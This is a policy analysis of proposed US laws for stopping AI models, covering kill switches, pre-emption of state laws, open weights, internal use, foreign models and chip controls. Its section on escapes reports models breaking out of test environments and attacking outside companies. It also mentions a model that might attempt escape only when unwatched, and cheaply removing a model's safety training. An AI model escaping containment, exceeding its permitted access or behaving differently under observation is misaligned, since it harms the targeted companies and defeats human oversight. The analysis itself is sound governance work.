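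These safeguards work much better against a long shutdown than a short one. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $1.2 billion in a 45-day shutdown, and would probably make concessions before a judge saw the case. Early court review, as in Anthropic's framework, would fix most of this problem. It need not make the public less safe, because the model could stay offline while the judge considered the evidence.

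### The security of an off switch

The Kill Switch Act would require every large provider to maintain a system that can cut off all users of a model. Such a system is an obvious target for hackers. If hospitals and power companies depend on the model, a foreign government could cause serious disruption by triggering the shutdown during a crisis.

Providers of hosted models mostly have this ability already, however. Anthropic cut off all of Fable's users within five hours of Lutnick's letter, and OpenAI has since built a central system to halt jobs. Under the bill, officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so the government would not control the switch directly. The bill would add danger mainly by making the switch faster and more automatic, which leaves less time to notice a false command. It directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure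 and the option of moving customers to a backup or an older model.

It is also risky to rely on a shutdown procedure that nobody has practised. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that an emergency law is of little use unless people know what evidence triggers it, who may act and whether the shutdown procedure works. OpenAI's experience in September supports this. Its staff took two and a half hours to stop a run, partly because they weren't sure whether they should. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to shut a model down but doesn't expressly require drills.

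### Could officials act in time?

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the FRONTIER Act, objects that the Act's strongest powers apply only to harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Below that, a company has to report a loss of control, but the Secretary can't issue an emergency order. The commentary also warns that outsiders couldn't tell from a drop in reports whether a developer had trained its model not to attempt escapes or had accidentally taught it to attempt them only when nobody was watching.

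The definition partly answers the objection because it is based on the harm a model might do, not the harm it has already done. In practice, though, it is hard to prove that risk before anything has gone wrong. A proposal in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) could help. Federal agencies and national laboratories would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If the Commerce Department adopted such levels as its published methods, section 8 would require it to apply them before making a finding. Developers would then know in advance what might get a model stopped, provided the agencies could devise tests that worked.

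Combining the two bills would also help. The FRONTIER Act covers models that people could misuse, while the Kill Switch Act allows a limited response to a minor loss of control, before anyone has to argue about whether a 50-death threshold is met. But Congress would have to reconcile the bills, because section 8's exclusivity clause could prevent Homeland Security from acting in the most serious cases.

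### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill sets no end date.

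The bill could leave a gap between state and federal rules, because it doesn't delay the ban on state rules but gives large developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. If it became law on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement that day, while the federal replacement might not apply until 1 March 2028. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal equivalent takes effect.

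Supporters can fairly say that the federal rules would be stronger than the state laws in some ways. The state laws contain no emergency stop like section 8, and the federal bill would make developers report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. California officials decided that OpenAI's July attack did not have to be reported under SB 53, a conclusion that would have been much harder for federal officials to reach under the bill.

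But Congress can add a federal power without overriding state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged the Senate not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. Anthropic's framework would allow federal pre-emption only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals, and only for the functions Congress takes over.

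A third group in the House would leave the states free to go further. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes outside checks on developers, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still taking advice on the text, so the outline doesn't settle how long an order could last or when a court could review it.

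Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January, which they think could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

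## Open weights, internal use and foreign models

An emergency order works best against a hosted model. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter, because they all reached the model through computers Anthropic controlled. The letter would have achieved much less if Anthropic had already published the weights, or if the developer had been based in Shanghai. A rule that applies only at release also doesn't stop the developer's own staff from using an unreleased model.

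### Weights that nobody can recall

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could do nothing about the copies people had already made.

Anyone with the weights can also change them. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer of an open model therefore can't rely on refusals or filters, and it can't see misuse or close an abusive account. Testing only the released version would also reveal little about what users could turn it into. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even that version fell short of its "High" threshold.

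A rough calculation shows how much more certain an examiner needs to be that a model is safe if its weights will be published. Suppose a model helps criminals do $10 million of damage a day, and the developer discovers this after 30 days. If the model is hosted, the developer switches it off and the damage stops at $300 million. If people have downloaded the weights, the damage continues until the victims learn to protect themselves. If that takes two years, the total is $7.3 billion. If the release brings $500 million of benefits either way, hosting the model is worthwhile even if it is certain to have this flaw, but publishing the weights is worthwhile only if the chance of the flaw is below about 7%.

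Levers that apply before publication work as well on open weights as on a hosted model. After the weights are published, an order can stop the developer from distributing more copies and make large cloud companies stop hosting the model, but it won't affect people who run their own copies.

### Why the US framework leaves open models out

The US framework for testing models before release, which the White House finished in August 2026, exempts American open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *White House AI Review Excludes US Open-Weight Models* (2026), it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, though officials may review open models later if the models' abilities increase sharply. Gao (2026), in *White House Calls AI Giants to a Closed-Door Meeting*, reports that government advisers told companies on 4 August that they would not test open models for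 now.

The exemption is easier to defend if open models are well behind closed ones. In late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and trailed the best closed models by some months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the average gap at about a year in 2024 and about three months in October 2025. If an open model matches Fable's hacking skills three months after Fable's launch, software companies have had three months to find and fix their weaknesses with Fable or something like it. The short gap also limits what officials gain by stopping a closed model, since the public may get similar abilities from an open one within months.

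Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have jointly argued against early restrictions on open models. According to Gao, they say that open models increase competition and help defenders protect their systems, and that without them a few closed companies would control the market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that open models improve security and speed up innovation. All three companies also have a commercial interest; for instance, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers.

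Competition is a good reason not to burden small developers, but a test for only the few most capable models would hardly affect those developers. The security argument is harder to judge. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and outside researchers can examine it more closely than a closed one. But attackers can use the same model without filters or monitoring. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, examined how much danger open weights added beyond that of other available tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but advised the government to keep monitoring the risk and be ready to act.

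That was a sensible answer for the models of 2024. Since then the government has forced a closed model offline because of its hacking abilities, and open models may soon have similar ones. Officials say they could review an open model whose abilities jump. To do so in time, they would have to learn of the jump before the developer published the weights, and the voluntary framework doesn't require anyone to tell them. Open-source developers may not know what would count as a jump, because the White House generally left them out when it previewed the framework (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

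### The escapes from test environments

A model can also do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

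*AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days and also targeted a customer of another AI company. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas an outside contractor had mistakenly left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. Anthropic's problem was therefore easier to fix, but it had gone unnoticed for months.

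Several laws were in force in July, but none of them required OpenAI to get permission for the test or clearly allowed an official to stop it:

- California's SB 53 applied to OpenAI, but state officials decided that the attack was not serious enough for a mandatory report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.
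- The EU's duties for the riskiest models had applied since 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, and lawyers dispute whether they cover testing at all.
- The US executive order was seven weeks old and concerned access before a release.
- Federal law makes it a crime to break into a computer intentionally, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack.

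California sued four months after the attack, having struggled to find out what had happened even with subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent report.

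### How the main laws treat internal use

In April 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, called the governance of models inside AI companies "a critical blind spot", and the main laws still do little to address it.

| Law or bill | What it requires for internal use | Can officials use it to stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers assess catastrophic risks and send the state summaries, normally every three months | No |
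| EU AI Act | Nothing for purely internal processes, with some exceptions | Doubtful unless the model is also on the market |
| China's generative AI measures | Nothing if the public can't use the service | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, though a developer may ask whether an unfinished model is covered | No |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Large developers report losses of control | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

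The New York and Illinois laws won't make developers get permission for internal use either. A summary every three months may reveal a pattern of risky behaviour, but it could come too late to stop an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which lasted only two and a half days.

The explanatory introduction to the EU's AI Act excludes internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If an unreleased model does much of the engineering behind a company's chatbot, the Commission could argue that this work is essential to the chatbot and therefore not excluded. No court has considered the limits of that argument.

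A rule for internal use also needs a different trigger, because release happens on a particular date, while staff start using a model gradually, often before its training is complete. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and a law could attach a gate to the same step. Inspectors would need access to the company's records or computers to check compliance. The weights of an internal model could also be stolen, and the thief could then run the model as freely as an open one.

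### Models from abroad

An authority has little power over a foreign developer that doesn't need its market, as Italy found when DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it. South Korea had more success. In February 2025, after its privacy regulator intervened, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there, and it restored them in April after changing its privacy policy. During the suspension, existing users could still use the app, and the website remained available.

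Officials can also pressure companies within their jurisdiction. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. EU law required the companies to consider the report but not to remove the app. A 2024 US law was stricter with TikTok. It barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app while its Chinese owner controlled it, with a penalty of $5,000 per user. With 170 million American users, that could have reached $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025 but restored it within a month, after President Trump suspended enforcement. The law covers services on which users see one another's posts, so Congress would probably need to pass a new law to cover chatbots.

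Governments can also refuse to use a foreign model. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices in February 2025, and several American states banned it from theirs. Such bans protect official data but don't affect the public's access.

The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology goes further. In 2024 the department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating it. That ban was effective because antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working without them.

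Foreign open-weight models are the hardest to control. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. It fits on a single server with eight chips that have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and such a server rents for tens of dollars an hour. If the US government banned the model, American banks and cloud companies would stop using it, but a criminal could still run it on a server in another country. China's government is better placed to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model, and its draft export controls might give it some power over such releases.

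### Chips and cloud computing

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, most of which American companies design. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies can rent them in data centres outside China. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would increase China's total computing power for AI by about 60%.

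BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, has long held that remote access to chips is not an export. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly gets around this by regulating the chips themselves (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to export chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials think buyers are especially likely to pass chips on.

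"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California, but they could host dozens of copies of R1. The rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for these companies to "train advanced SI models" ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). The threshold fits that aim, but it does much less to stop the companies from running existing models.

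An American data centre that buys its chips at home doesn't export them, so it appears to fall outside the rule. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would close that gap. It would let BIS require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over the internet, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

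The House bill could also settle the dispute over the June order against Anthropic. According to IAPS, the bill's definition of remote access appears to include finished software services, which would give BIS clear authority over access to AI models. Anthropic could then need a licence to give a Canadian student in Boston access to Fable, but not an American on holiday in Rome, because the definition covers only foreign persons. The Senate's version is much narrower, covering only rented computing infrastructure and only customers linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. IAPS wants the Senate version to include managed services for training models, and says that if Congress extends the law to models, it should set careful limits. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

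The November rule removed the category for AI model weights from the export control list. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. To restrict another model through export law, officials would again have to send a private letter or write a new rule.

Chip controls are a poor way to stop a particular release. Once a model is finished, the developer has already used the chips needed to train it, and running it for a small group takes far fewer. New export rules don't remove chips from data centres that already have them. Cutting off a developer's supply would also delay the developer's harmless models and any medical research on the same machines.

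Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a more precise tool: chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, or that enforce a limit on the size of a training run. They acknowledge that the hardware isn't ready. Even if it worked perfectly, it would restrict training, months before anyone knew what the model could do.

A cloud company can act much faster. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. A developer that depends on one cloud provider is similarly exposed, so officials who can't order a developer to stop may try to persuade its provider to cut it off. That would be soft pressure, with the same weaknesses as the existing informal system. The Cloud Security Act, a House bill from June 2026, would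 let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It wouldn't give officials the power to cut anyone off.

### How far each lever reaches

The grid assumes that a law provides the lever, which is often not yet true.

| | Hosted release | Open weights | Internal use | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
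| Hard stop | Strong, because the developer can switch the model off within hours | Strong before publication but weak afterwards, because copies survive | Strong if officials find out in time, because the developer controls the computers | Weak, because officials can block a website but users can get around the block |
| Conditional gate | Strong, because the developer can't sell the model without approval | Strong, because it applies while there is still only one copy | Weak if release triggers it, stronger if training or staff use does | Moderate for developers that want local customers, weak for free downloads |
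| Waiting period | Moderate, because officials get time to test and can still act later | Moderate, because defenders get a head start but officials have only one chance to object | Weak, because there is no launch date to count back from | Weak, because a developer with no local business can ignore it |
| Soft pressure | Moderate, because customers can leave and bad publicity costs sales | Weak after publication, because the developer no longer controls who uses the model | Weak, because outsiders rarely see what happens inside the company | Weak, because bans on government use leave everyone else free to use the model |
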